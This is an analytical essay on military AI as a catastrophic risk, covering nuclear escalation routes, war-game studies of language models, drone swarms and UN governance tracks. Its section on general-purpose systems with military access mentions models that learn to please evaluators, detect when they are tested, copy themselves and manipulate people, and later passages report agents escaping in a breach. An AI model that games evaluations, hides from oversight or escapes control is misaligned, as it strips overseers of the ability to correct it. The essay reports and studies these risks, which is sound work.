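Advisers who compare military AI with runaway AI usually associate military AI with frequent, limited harm, such as targeting errors, and runaway AI with rare disasters. If military AI could also kill millions of people, they would have to redo the comparison, and a body that studies catastrophic risk would have little reason to exclude military AI.

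In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people within several years, across several regions of the world. The atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima killed at least 140,000 people, far below this threshold.

They concluded that autonomous weapons alone probably couldn't cause a catastrophe on this scale in the near future, but that AI used in or around nuclear weapons might. Other proposed routes involve the speed of crises, the race to develop AI, and general-purpose systems that escape control. Each route requires several things to go wrong in turn, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

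### A crisis that moves too fast

Suppose two nuclear-armed states confront each other at sea. For AI to turn this into a catastrophe, roughly five things have to happen:

1. One side's officers rely on AI to interpret what the other side is doing.
2. The system gets it wrong.
3. The officers act before anyone has checked.
4. The other side thinks the action was deliberate and hits back harder.
5. Neither government stops before somebody uses nuclear weapons.

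The first step is already partly true. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, a Global Challenges Foundation report, Denise Garcia (2026) writes that several countries use decision-support systems in military operations. Garcia, who was also a GC REAIM commissioner, argues that armies adopt AI to reduce uncertainty on the battlefield, but that the systems add new uncertainty because they can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data.

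The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives reasons to expect the second step. An enemy can feed false signals to sensors or corrupt the data that a system learns from, and standard tests rarely include this kind of deception. The report draws on workshops with more than 300 people, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid for the work.

The argument depends most on the third step. The Federation of American Scientists considers shorter decision time the most important way AI affects stability between nuclear powers. Officers in a hurry are more likely to defer to a machine, although they may also ignore a correct warning from a system that has been wrong before. Garcia fears that leaders will feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand what is happening.

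Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to think, as GC REAIM noted. A crisis speeds up only if one side uses that time to act sooner. The Federation of American Scientists expects that to happen, because a government that pauses to check may fear losing the advantage of moving first. This is plausible, but it's a claim about incentives, and nobody has observed it in a nuclear crisis.

The last two steps don't require AI. A strike on a radar station that serves both conventional and nuclear forces could look like the start of an attempt to disarm the other side. A leader who has retaliated in public will find it hard to admit that the first warning was a mistake.

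If each of the five steps had an even chance of happening, independently of the others, one crisis in 32 would end in nuclear war. These odds are only an illustration, and the steps aren't independent, because time pressure makes several of them more likely at once. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that there are few, if any, real cases of AI supporting decisions in nuclear or near-nuclear crises. Officials therefore rely on comparisons with the Cold War, which may not apply.

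### AI in nuclear warning and command

The most frightening version of this risk is a machine that can launch nuclear weapons by itself. The Soviet Union came close to building one late in the Cold War, when it deployed Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". If its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, Perimeter could launch the country's missiles semi-automatically, with a few human operators still involved.

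Sceptics have a strong answer to this version. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues found little serious interest in automating launches, although some American commentators had called for the United States to have its own Dead Hand. There is also a technical obstacle, since engineers have few reliable images of targets such as mobile missile launchers to train a system on.

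But a president who keeps the authority to launch still depends on other people and machines for information. For AI to cause a war this way, it would have to contribute to a false warning, the people checking the warning would have to believe it, and the president would have to decide to fire before the supposed missiles landed. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American attack that wasn't happening, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, didn't believe it. The Federation of American Scientists cites the case to show how dangerous a false alarm can be, but it can support arguments that AI would lower the risk as well as arguments that AI would raise it. The Soviet system wasn't modern AI, and better software might have noticed the error. But an officer who had seen better software be right many times might also have trusted it when it was wrong.

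AI could affect nuclear weapons without being part of the warning system. Maas and colleagues describe several ways:

- AI could fail in something that nuclear forces depend on, such as an electricity grid or the computers that carry intelligence.
- Convincing false information could mislead leaders during a crisis.
- A third country or a terrorist group could use AI to attack one side's command systems, and the victim could blame its rival.
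- AI could make it easier to track submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

GC REAIM discussed the same fear about submarines, which countries rely on to retaliate after a surprise attack. A government that thinks enemy drones have found its submarines has a reason to fire first, even if the drones don't actually work. Human control over the launch, which sceptics point to, doesn't remove this risk, because in this case people would choose to launch.

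The third way looks more plausible now than it did in 2023, when Maas and colleagues found no evidence that states were systematically using AI for cyberattacks. AI agents have since broken into a company's computers, though that doesn't mean they could get into a nuclear command system.

The evidence that military AI could cause a catastrophe through nuclear war is strongest on the number of deaths. American planners estimated in 1955 that their planned nuclear attack would kill 60 million people in the Soviet Union, and their 1962 plan would have killed about 285 million in the targeted countries. Maas and colleagues also cite research suggesting that smoke from even 100 nuclear explosions could damage harvests enough to put two billion people at risk of starvation. Scientists still disagree about these climate models, but a large nuclear war would pass the threshold of a million deaths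 even if it did not affect the climate.

### What language models do in nuclear war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) asked five language models, all now obsolete, to make decisions in an imaginary nuclear crisis. In each game, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The model chose each country's actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games for every combination of model and opening scenario.

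In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, did so in about 7 per cent, and the reason given in one of its outputs was "We have it! Let's use it." All the models tended to build up their armed forces, even in the scenario that began without an attack. The researchers called the study a proof of concept and warned that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results.

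In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers that loosely resembled the Cold War rivals. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

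In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions. Opponents became less aggressive after only a quarter of nuclear moves, counting threats as well as attacks. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents built into the game made its moves more extreme than the ones it had chosen.

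GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons in games with no fixed end, and it lost every one of those games to the other models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won three quarters of the time. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain all of the change. Even so, an army that tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have been badly misled about how it behaves.

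The rules of the game probably explain some of the aggression. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a side with enough territory won, so conceding would have moved a model closer to losing. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and very willing to take risks. But the rules can't explain all of it, because the models behaved very differently under the same rules. In one game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing.

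Jensen and colleagues got a much less alarming result from a much larger study. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, no model chose the option of using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers, though the models chose the option of threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

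Part of the gap between 95 per cent and 2 per cent arises because Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions each, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, a little under half of such games would include it. So even a model that almost never recommends nuclear use could be dangerous if an army consulted it throughout a long crisis. The rest presumably comes from differences in rules, scenarios and models.

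A third experiment shows how much the set-up matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models each make one move in a game against a country that had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. The instructions told them that their leaders expected to win, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when it had to reason in English, even though it was already winning, and in 37 per cent when it had to reason in Japanese from the same English prompt.

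GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the newer studies, so its results can be compared.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | A long crisis with a nuclear-armed rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | A similar crisis with a fixed end | Every game |
| Touchent | One move against a country that couldn't retaliate | 93–100% of runs, depending on language and scenario |
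| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question about a crisis involving a real country | Under 2% of answers |

Each of these figures mostly reflects the game the model played rather than its tendency to start a nuclear war. The answers also varied within a single study. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and in 24 per cent of cases in the crisis scenarios, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

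These studies are good evidence against assuming that safety training will make a model cautious in every crisis. They are also a reason for a defence ministry not to buy an AI adviser whose answer changes when someone repeats the question. But they provide very little evidence about the probability of a real nuclear war. In a real command system, a model's advice would pass through officers who could question or reject it and who, unlike the model, might have families in the cities at risk. None of these four experiments included such officers.

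Fewer studies compare the models with human players. Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so it is unclear whether threatening nuclear war in 20 per cent of those scenarios is reckless or normal. They recommend collecting experts' answers to the same questions and studying how people make decisions with the models.

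### Cheap drones and mass killing

FLI's film about tiny killer drones suggests a much simpler route, in which someone builds enough cheap autonomous weapons to kill hundreds of thousands of people and sends them to crowded places. To kill a million people across several regions, the attacker would need an enormous number of working drones, a way to get them close to their victims, and weak defences almost everywhere. An attacker that already had nuclear or biological weapons would also need a reason to prefer drones.

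Drones may be cheap enough to use for mass killing. Anthony Aguirre of FLI estimated that each drone might cost $100. If half failed and delivery doubled the cost, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million, and killing a million would take two million drones and $400 million. Maas and colleagues compare this with an American B61 nuclear bomb, which costs about $4.9 million without the aircraft to carry it. They conclude that drones look somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. The comparison hardly matters for a terrorist group, which may be able to buy drone parts but can't buy a B61.

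Maas and colleagues also doubted that factories could supply enough drones, but this argument now looks weak. They cited a 2019 forecast that armed forces worldwide would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. The armies fighting in Ukraine have since used far more small armed drones than that. Even in 2020, people bought about five million consumer drones, although most would have made poor weapons.

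Delivery is a much bigger obstacle. Small drones can't fly far or carry much, so an attacker would have to bring two million of them near crowds in several parts of the world without anyone noticing. A terrorist group would struggle to hide preparations on that scale. A major power might manage it, but major powers already have missiles that would work faster. Alexey Turchin, who has studied the question in detail, thinks drone swarms could become a catastrophic risk only under unusual conditions, including extremely low prices and defences that fail to keep up.

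Sceptics are probably right that autonomous weapons are no worse than existing weapons in terms of how many people one attack could kill. Maas and colleagues allow for some exceptions that need more research. Drones could spread a biological weapon, for example, in which case the number of deaths would depend mostly on the disease. They could also attack nuclear power plants or other sites that many countries depend on.

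A government could also use the drones against its own people. It would control the territory, have years to do the killing and face few defences. Governments have committed genocide with much simpler weapons, but they needed many people willing to take part. Autonomous weapons could remove that requirement. A genocide confined to one country would fall outside the definition of a global catastrophe, so an advisory body that used the definition to decide what deserves attention would miss one of the strongest reasons to worry about these weapons.

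### A race that cuts safety testing

An arms race can cause a catastrophe only indirectly. Leaders have to believe that falling behind would be disastrous, and that belief has to lead someone to skip or shorten a test that would have found a dangerous fault. The faulty system then has to control or influence something that can do enormous damage.

The proposed Manhattan Project for AGI and Hegseth's instruction to put speed ahead of alignment are good evidence for the belief. The Federation of American Scientists agrees with RAND that expecting a breakthrough can be dangerous even if none comes, and adds that the expectation might lead governments to weaken safety rules.

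There is less evidence about what happens next. The Federation of American Scientists says that organisations often measure success by how many AI systems they deploy or how quickly they deploy them, which gives officials a reason to rush. Maas and colleagues borrow the phrase "technology roulette" for adopting systems before anyone knows whether they are safe. Neither source gives an example of a military system that harmed people because a race led someone to cancel a test. Secrecy would make such a case hard to find, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

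Armies also have strong reasons to test, since a commander doesn't want a weapon that fails in battle or attacks friendly troops. Maas and colleagues note that well-publicised failures of early systems can make armed forces more cautious. Testing and caution work well against faults that appear often, but a warning system could operate for 20 years without anyone discovering a fault that appears only during a nuclear crisis. A race is therefore most dangerous where it affects systems that armies rarely or never use under real conditions.

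### A general-purpose system with military access

In the last route, an army gives a general-purpose AI system access to its networks, data and tools, and the system then pursues something its users didn't intend. This could become a catastrophe only if tests missed the problem, the system's access was wide enough to do great harm, and people couldn't stop it in time.

The Federation of American Scientists compares such a system to an employee who betrays an organisation from inside. Guards at the gate do little to stop someone who already has a pass. An agent with passwords and permission to act can do far more by itself than a model that only answers questions.

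Developers train models on targets that are easy to measure, such as whether evaluators like an answer. A capable model may learn to please the evaluators instead of doing what they want. It may also learn to recognise when someone is testing it, and the UN's scientific panel says leading models are getting better at this. Evidence from civilian systems therefore supports the first part of this route to catastrophe. So far, only argument supports the later part, in which such a system gets enough military power to kill on a huge scale and nobody can turn it off. The Federation of American Scientists writes that current systems don't seem to have all the abilities this would require.

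It isn't obvious how much military access would add to the risk of catastrophe. The Federation of American Scientists thinks a sufficiently capable rogue system wouldn't need an army of robots, because it could steal money, copy itself onto other computers and manipulate people through ordinary networks. A civilian system could do all of that, but military access would put the system closer to weapons, and secrecy would leave fewer outsiders able to notice something wrong.

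In 2017, the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on Russia's armed forces, spread beyond its targets and did more than $10 billion of damage. The Federation of American Scientists uses NotPetya and the COVID-19 pandemic as partial models for rogue AI. NotPetya shows that a military can release something it cannot contain. But it is weak evidence about a system that has goals and adapts when people fight back, because NotPetya did neither.

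People might also lose control without an AI rebelling or having hostile aims. The Federation of American Scientists describes a "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over one task after another to systems they understand less and less. Officers who rely on software for analysis may lose the skill to do it themselves, and then they can't tell when the software is wrong. Garcia imagines wars in which people observe an escalation that they started but can't control. Armies could check for this gradual loss of control by regularly making their staff work without the software.

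### How much AI adds to older dangers

Advisers would be wrong to call all military AI a catastrophic risk, because most of it is mundane. Maas and colleagues cite the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who expected most uses to be in areas such as logistics and training. One of the most successful early examples was a program that helped the US military plan transport during the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon's research agency claimed that this program alone had repaid 30 years of spending on AI.

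Some uses of military AI, such as catching false alarms, could also make a catastrophe less likely. Even Garcia, who is mostly worried about military AI, accepts that it could bring faster responses and fewer casualties. The same kind of system could therefore raise or lower the chance of nuclear war, depending on how an army used it.

Even a small effect of AI on the chance of nuclear war would matter a great deal, but the evidence can't yet show whether AI makes such a war more or less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear war is 1 in 200 each year and that the war would kill 100 million people. Raising or lowering that chance by a tenth would add or prevent 50,000 expected deaths a year. Nobody could detect either change from history, since no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war.

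The nuclear routes still have the strongest case for inclusion in an inquiry into catastrophic risk. The weapons exist and could kill far more than a million people, false alarms have happened, and experiments show that language models give unstable advice about nuclear crises. However, the claim that AI would turn a crisis into a war still rests on argument. The evidence mostly suggests that mass killing by drones will not cause a global catastrophe in the near future. Assessments of how an arms race would affect safety testing, and of the danger from a general-purpose system inside an army, depend much more on reasoning about what governments and future machines would do.

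Governments could test one of the uncertain steps fairly cheaply. They could put experienced officers through simulated false alarms, give only half of them an AI adviser, and count how many in each group recommended a nuclear response.

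## Whether the separation holds in practice

In 2026 the UN still held separate talks on civilian and military AI. Diplomats met in Geneva in July for the civilian talks, with a new scientific report to consider, and again in November for military talks on autonomous weapons. Neither meeting's mandate covered how AI might contribute to a nuclear war.

Supporters of this arrangement say that leaving out armed forces makes agreement possible. Critics say that it leaves nobody responsible for some dangers that belong to both tracks. The events of 2026 give both claims some support, but they support the first much less than a quick comparison of the two tracks suggests.

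### What the civilian track agreed on

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned of catastrophic outcomes and reported that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, said at the launch on 1 July that 40 people who had never worked together had written the report in about a month and a half, according to the UN transcript. The members included a Russian, two Chinese and two Americans. The statement about control is strong for such a mixed group, although no member had to endorse every point.

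Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that a text negotiated by 40 scientists moves towards the middle of their views, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. The panel is therefore likely to understate risks more often than it exaggerates them.

The co-chairs also credited the panel's agreement to the split between science and policy, which leaves recommendations to governments. An AFP reporter objected that climate scientists had spent decades describing the problem and that it hadn't worked. Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different and that mixing them distorts the facts. He gave the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries as an example.

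A panel that studied the military could keep science and policy apart in the same way, so the co-chairs' account gives little support to the idea that the military exclusion produced the agreement. It doesn't refute the idea either, since nobody at the briefing asked them about it. The co-chairs also want their mandate renewed, so they have no reason to start an argument about weapons.

Governments took up the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July. Bengio said the Dialogue's task was to find convergence among states on what to do, but the resolution behind it asks for little more than consultations, and the second meeting isn't due until May 2027, in New York. The civilian track has therefore shown that scientists from rival countries can agree on facts, but not yet the more important part of the claim, that their governments can agree on rules when weapons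 are excluded.

### A treaty due by 2026

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked world leaders to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons by 2026 (Northeast Herald, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). They repeated the call in August 2026. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes them as saying that a conference in Geneva that November offered "the clearest path available".

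The year had begun badly for the military track. At the February summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, fewer than half of the states endorsed the declaration, which was voluntary. In November, by contrast, states could have started work on a treaty, because that meeting was a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where the convention's members decide what its expert group will do next.

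Even the optimistic plans ran past the original deadline. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) described two. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

The conference didn't adopt either plan. Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the laws of war and plainly wants a treaty, followed the text through the week. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), he writes that Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol, but by Thursday evening all the important parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, and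 nobody seemed to know what that meant.

At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still required the expert group to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of those words, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow hadn't given instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

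The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's count halfway through the conference. The 98 include states that were only open to negotiating.

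Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". He was right to a small extent, because the group must now produce an instrument, whereas its previous mandate was to formulate elements of one. But the ICRC regretted the outcome, which failed to meet the call it had made in 2023. The earliest possible text would be two years late by that standard, and it may be only advisory.

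### Subject or voting rule

The civilian track produced a frank report in six weeks, while the military track spent five days removing one verb. This contrast seems to support separating the two, though differences in how the tracks reached decisions may explain it as much as the difference in subject.

| Decision in 2026 | Covers armed forces? | How states decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing the UN panel's members, February | No | Majority vote | 117 to 2 |
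| Declaration at the A Coruña summit, February | Yes | Each state chose whether to sign | 35 of 85 signed |
| UN resolution that Løvold cites as support for controls on AI weapons, October | Yes | Majority vote | 163 in favour |
| Mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons, November | Yes | Consensus | Weakened until nobody objected |

Military AI did better than civilian AI when states could decide by majority vote. If the General Assembly had needed consensus to appoint the panel, either the United States or Paraguay could have blocked it alone, and people would now be citing that failure as proof that states can't agree even on civilian AI.

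The two tracks also had different tasks, since scientists were describing evidence and diplomats were deciding whether to limit their own armies. A fairer comparison would be between the UN panel and GC REAIM, whose 17 commissioners dealt only with military AI and also agreed on a long report. Experts seem able to agree on either subject as long as their text is not binding.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute blamed the consensus rule for an "empty agreement". Paul Hannon, a reader of Løvold's article, wrote that the rule gives every state a veto and that the convention has achieved nothing of substance since 1995. He exaggerates slightly, since its members adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003, but he is mostly right. Løvold expects the states that want rules to pursue them elsewhere. They could write a treaty by majority vote, as others did with landmines, but it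 would leave out the armies that matter most.

Excluding military AI probably makes the Dialogue less contentious. A delegation that blocks the agenda on the first morning of other talks would have done the same in a Dialogue that discussed drones. This is a good reason to exclude military AI from the Dialogue, where governments have to agree with each other, but a much weaker reason to exclude it from the panel, where only the scientists have to agree.

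### Where the panel has to stop

The exclusion in the panel's mandate limits the risks its report can cover, and sometimes a single word reflects that limit. The report warns that advanced AI could let "novice private actors" commit fraud, hack computers or misuse biotechnology. Elsewhere it mentions that models might help private actors spread biological threats. The word "private" keeps both passages within the mandate. A state laboratory could misuse the same model with far more money and skill, but the members had to leave that risk out.

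The report's discussion of hacking has the same gap. It describes how Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. After the developers of the Firefox browser began using such models, they went from fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month to fixing 423 in April 2026. Attackers and defenders can use this ability equally well, and the panel worries about it falling into the wrong hands. But many of the most capable hackers work for militaries and intelligence agencies, and the report doesn't explain how Mythos changes the balance between two hostile cyber commands, which a minister may want to know.

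The report treats governments as a possible source of harm, but only where their militaries aren't involved. It discusses mass surveillance by states, and a study of 37 countries in which language models rated those with tighter media control more favourably.

Bengio himself did not keep to that separation at the launch. Asked about the gap between rich and poor countries, he said that if AI keeps improving exponentially, economic power, military power and influence over public opinion could all become tools of domination. This was an aside in a press briefing, but it's hard to see how anyone could answer the question honestly without mentioning military power.

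The clearest sign of strain on the separation came in September, in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, its first brief on a single topic. The brief dealt with the Hugging Face breach, in which no human had directed the agents' individual steps. The panel noted that such failures can cross national borders, and that no company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. In the accompanying press release, the panel wrote that keeping AI safe may be becoming "a matter of collective security", and no longer only a question of how companies govern themselves.

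Collective security is the idea behind the UN Charter that states should treat a threat to one country's peace as a threat to all. The term is an odd choice for a panel that is not allowed to discuss armies. The panel was cautious, but if its suggestion is right, the next question would be what happens when the escaping agents belong to a defence ministry, which the panel cannot consider.

If hacking agents escaped from an army's test into a foreign hospital's computers, the government of that country would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether this was an accident or an attack. An adviser would need to know both how these agents behave and how states read each other's intentions. The UN panel has people who could help with the first, but it couldn't examine the case. The Geneva weapons group knows more about the second, but it wasn't set up to discuss this kind of weapon. Unlike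 the question of superintelligence, this gap doesn't depend on any system much more capable than those of 2026.

A wider mandate wouldn't automatically fill this gap. The panel could write its brief because OpenAI and Hugging Face had both published accounts and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had investigated independently. Few armies would publish such accounts or allow an independent investigation, so even a panel with the right to study military accidents would have no information about them, at least until a victim spoke up.

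Bodies with separate mandates also share people and methods. Balaraman Ravindran of GC REAIM, for example, sits on the UN panel. In a study of how civilian AI affects international peace, SIPRI (2025) found that responsible practice by developers can address the full range of risks, however people diagnose them. If a company fixes a model's tendency to deceive its evaluators, an army that buys the model also benefits. But SIPRI found that companies' progress was inconsistent, and developers cannot control what customers build on top of their models.

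### Legal exemptions for defence

Legislators have drawn the same line as the diplomats. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to AI systems marketed or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. In the same year, the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The treaty excludes national defence entirely. Governments needn't apply it to national security agencies either, but those agencies' work must still respect international law, including human rights.

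The drafters of these two AI laws could hardly have included armies even if they had wanted to. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 puts national defence outside its remit, and the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. So the exclusions weren't concessions made to reach agreement, or at least not only that. The laws are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that excluding armies makes binding rules possible, even though the United States and Britain both signed the Council of Europe's treaty.

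The word "exclusively" narrows the European exemption. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to farmers and to an army, the system has to meet the Act's requirements because one of its purposes is civilian. A version adapted for the army alone is exempt. The Act can also apply to software that an army commissioned if the police later start using it.

The Act also places duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the accompanying voluntary code lists loss of control among the risks they should assess. Developers make this assessment before all of a model's customers are known. European law therefore sensibly addresses catastrophic risk when the model is made, but it does not cover the model's later military use. An army may give the model secret data, new tools and permission to act, any of which could make the developer's original tests irrelevant.

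An advisory body doesn't have to leave the same gap. The European Commission has no power to regulate a member state's tanks, but a scientist doesn't need power over an army to write about how a model behaves when the army gives it new tools.

### Armies that buy civilian models

The separation is harder to defend because armies use AI that others built. Chinese military researchers have adapted models that anyone can download, and in the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

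One of these relationships broke down in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon said it wasn't seeking either use, but that a supplier had no right to decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain. OpenAI promptly made its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Anthropic went to court.

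Both sides had a reasonable argument. A democracy shouldn't leave its rules on the use of force to a company's terms of service, which the company can change whenever it likes. But Amodei's main point about weapons was factual: a certain kind of model fails too often for a certain kind of job. That claim can be tested, but neither of the UN's tracks is responsible for assessing the results. So a vendor and its customer, each with a great deal at stake, argued over it in public.

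The dispute also shows the risk of relying on companies to restrict autonomous weapons. For a while, one firm's contract contained roughly the limit that a majority of states later failed to get in Geneva. But that limit depended on the customer having no alternative supplier, and the customer had three others under contract.

The UN's division of labour does not explain all of this. The Pentagon was never going to let an international panel settle a procurement dispute, and American courts and legislators have a far better claim to decide it. The loss is mainly to other states, because a smaller country considering the same models for its own army has no independent assessment to consult. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Guterres said, according to Euronews, that the panel would let every state engage "on an equal footing", whatever its technological capacity. But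 on military AI, governments still depend on what vendors and allies choose to tell them.

Security officials are also taking more interest in models that no military commissioned. At the panel's launch, an Al Jazeera reporter said the US government had withdrawn two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable 5, and had restored access only the night before. He asked why the panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine models before their release. Bengio answered that making recommendations wasn't the panel's role. If governments treat commercial models as possible weapons, advisers who must treat them as purely civilian will give an outdated account of the market.

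### The Security Council hears both subjects

The Security Council is the only UN body that has routinely discussed the two subjects together. Its job is international peace, and its agenda is not restricted to the non-military domain. Britain chaired its first meeting on AI in July 2023. Guterres told the Council that both military and non-military uses could have very serious consequences for peace, and repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who later joined GC REAIM, warned that AI could put humanity at risk of extinction. He suggested that the Council consider a working group on both near-term and long-term challenges.

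The Council discussed AI again in December 2024 under an American chair and heard from two leading computer scientists, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. It returned to the subject in September 2025 under a South Korean chair, when Bengio was one of the experts who spoke. A few months later he was co-chairing a panel that is not allowed to discuss armed forces, so both bodies drew on the same expert's knowledge.

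These debates show that states can discuss drones and runaway AI in the same meeting, but they show little else. None of the three meetings produced a resolution, and Russia questioned from the start whether the Council should deal with AI. Speeches can easily cover both subjects because other states don't have to agree to them. The Council also has no scientists of its own, so its members hear from one or two invited experts for a few minutes each, and whoever holds the chair has a large say in choosing them.

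A finding that AI safety has become a matter of collective security would still naturally go to the Council. But any of its five permanent members can veto action. They include the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and Russia, which had just refused to negotiate at an overnight meeting in Geneva.

### What chemical and nuclear inspectors do

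Governments have managed dangerous technologies jointly before. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates phosgene by purpose, so a state may make it for plastics but not for shells. Governments must declare any factory that makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 193 member states, may inspect those that make more than 200 tonnes.

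That organisation also has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts, who advise it on new developments in chemistry. They can consider a new compound, or a new way of making an old one, without first asking whether a company or an army will use it. The board is probably the best existing model for an advisory body on AI that covers both kinds of use.

The nuclear system works by counting material. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material in peaceful use, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none has gone missing. The inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so they know what size of discrepancy to look for.

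The IAEA's inspection system exempts some military uses, although people who want a joint process for AI sometimes cite the agency as if it had abolished the line between civilian and military use. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises do not have to put their weapons programmes under inspection. Even a country without nuclear weapons may withdraw uranium from normal inspection to fuel a submarine, because the treaty forbids bombs but does not forbid other military uses.

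The comparison with AI also fails for a more basic reason. Chemical inspectors can treat civilian and military chemistry together because nearly every state has agreed that no army should have chemical weapons, and the inspectors' job is to check that none are there. AI inspectors would have no such rule to enforce. No government proposes to forbid military AI as a whole, and after November 2026 states haven't even agreed to negotiate over the part of it that worries them most.

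Models are also harder to count than plutonium, because an engineer can copy one onto a drive and carry it out of the building while the original stays in place. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that nobody can withdraw access to a model once its developer has released it openly. Inspectors could count the specialised chips in large data centres, which are bulky and use a lot of electricity. They might then learn who could train a very powerful model, but not whether the finished model was being used to plan deliveries for a supermarket or for an armoured brigade.

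These failures weaken the case for an inspectorate much more than the case for a joint advisory panel. The chemical board's scientists can say that a new production method is dangerous without counting anything, and AI scientists could say the same of a new training method.

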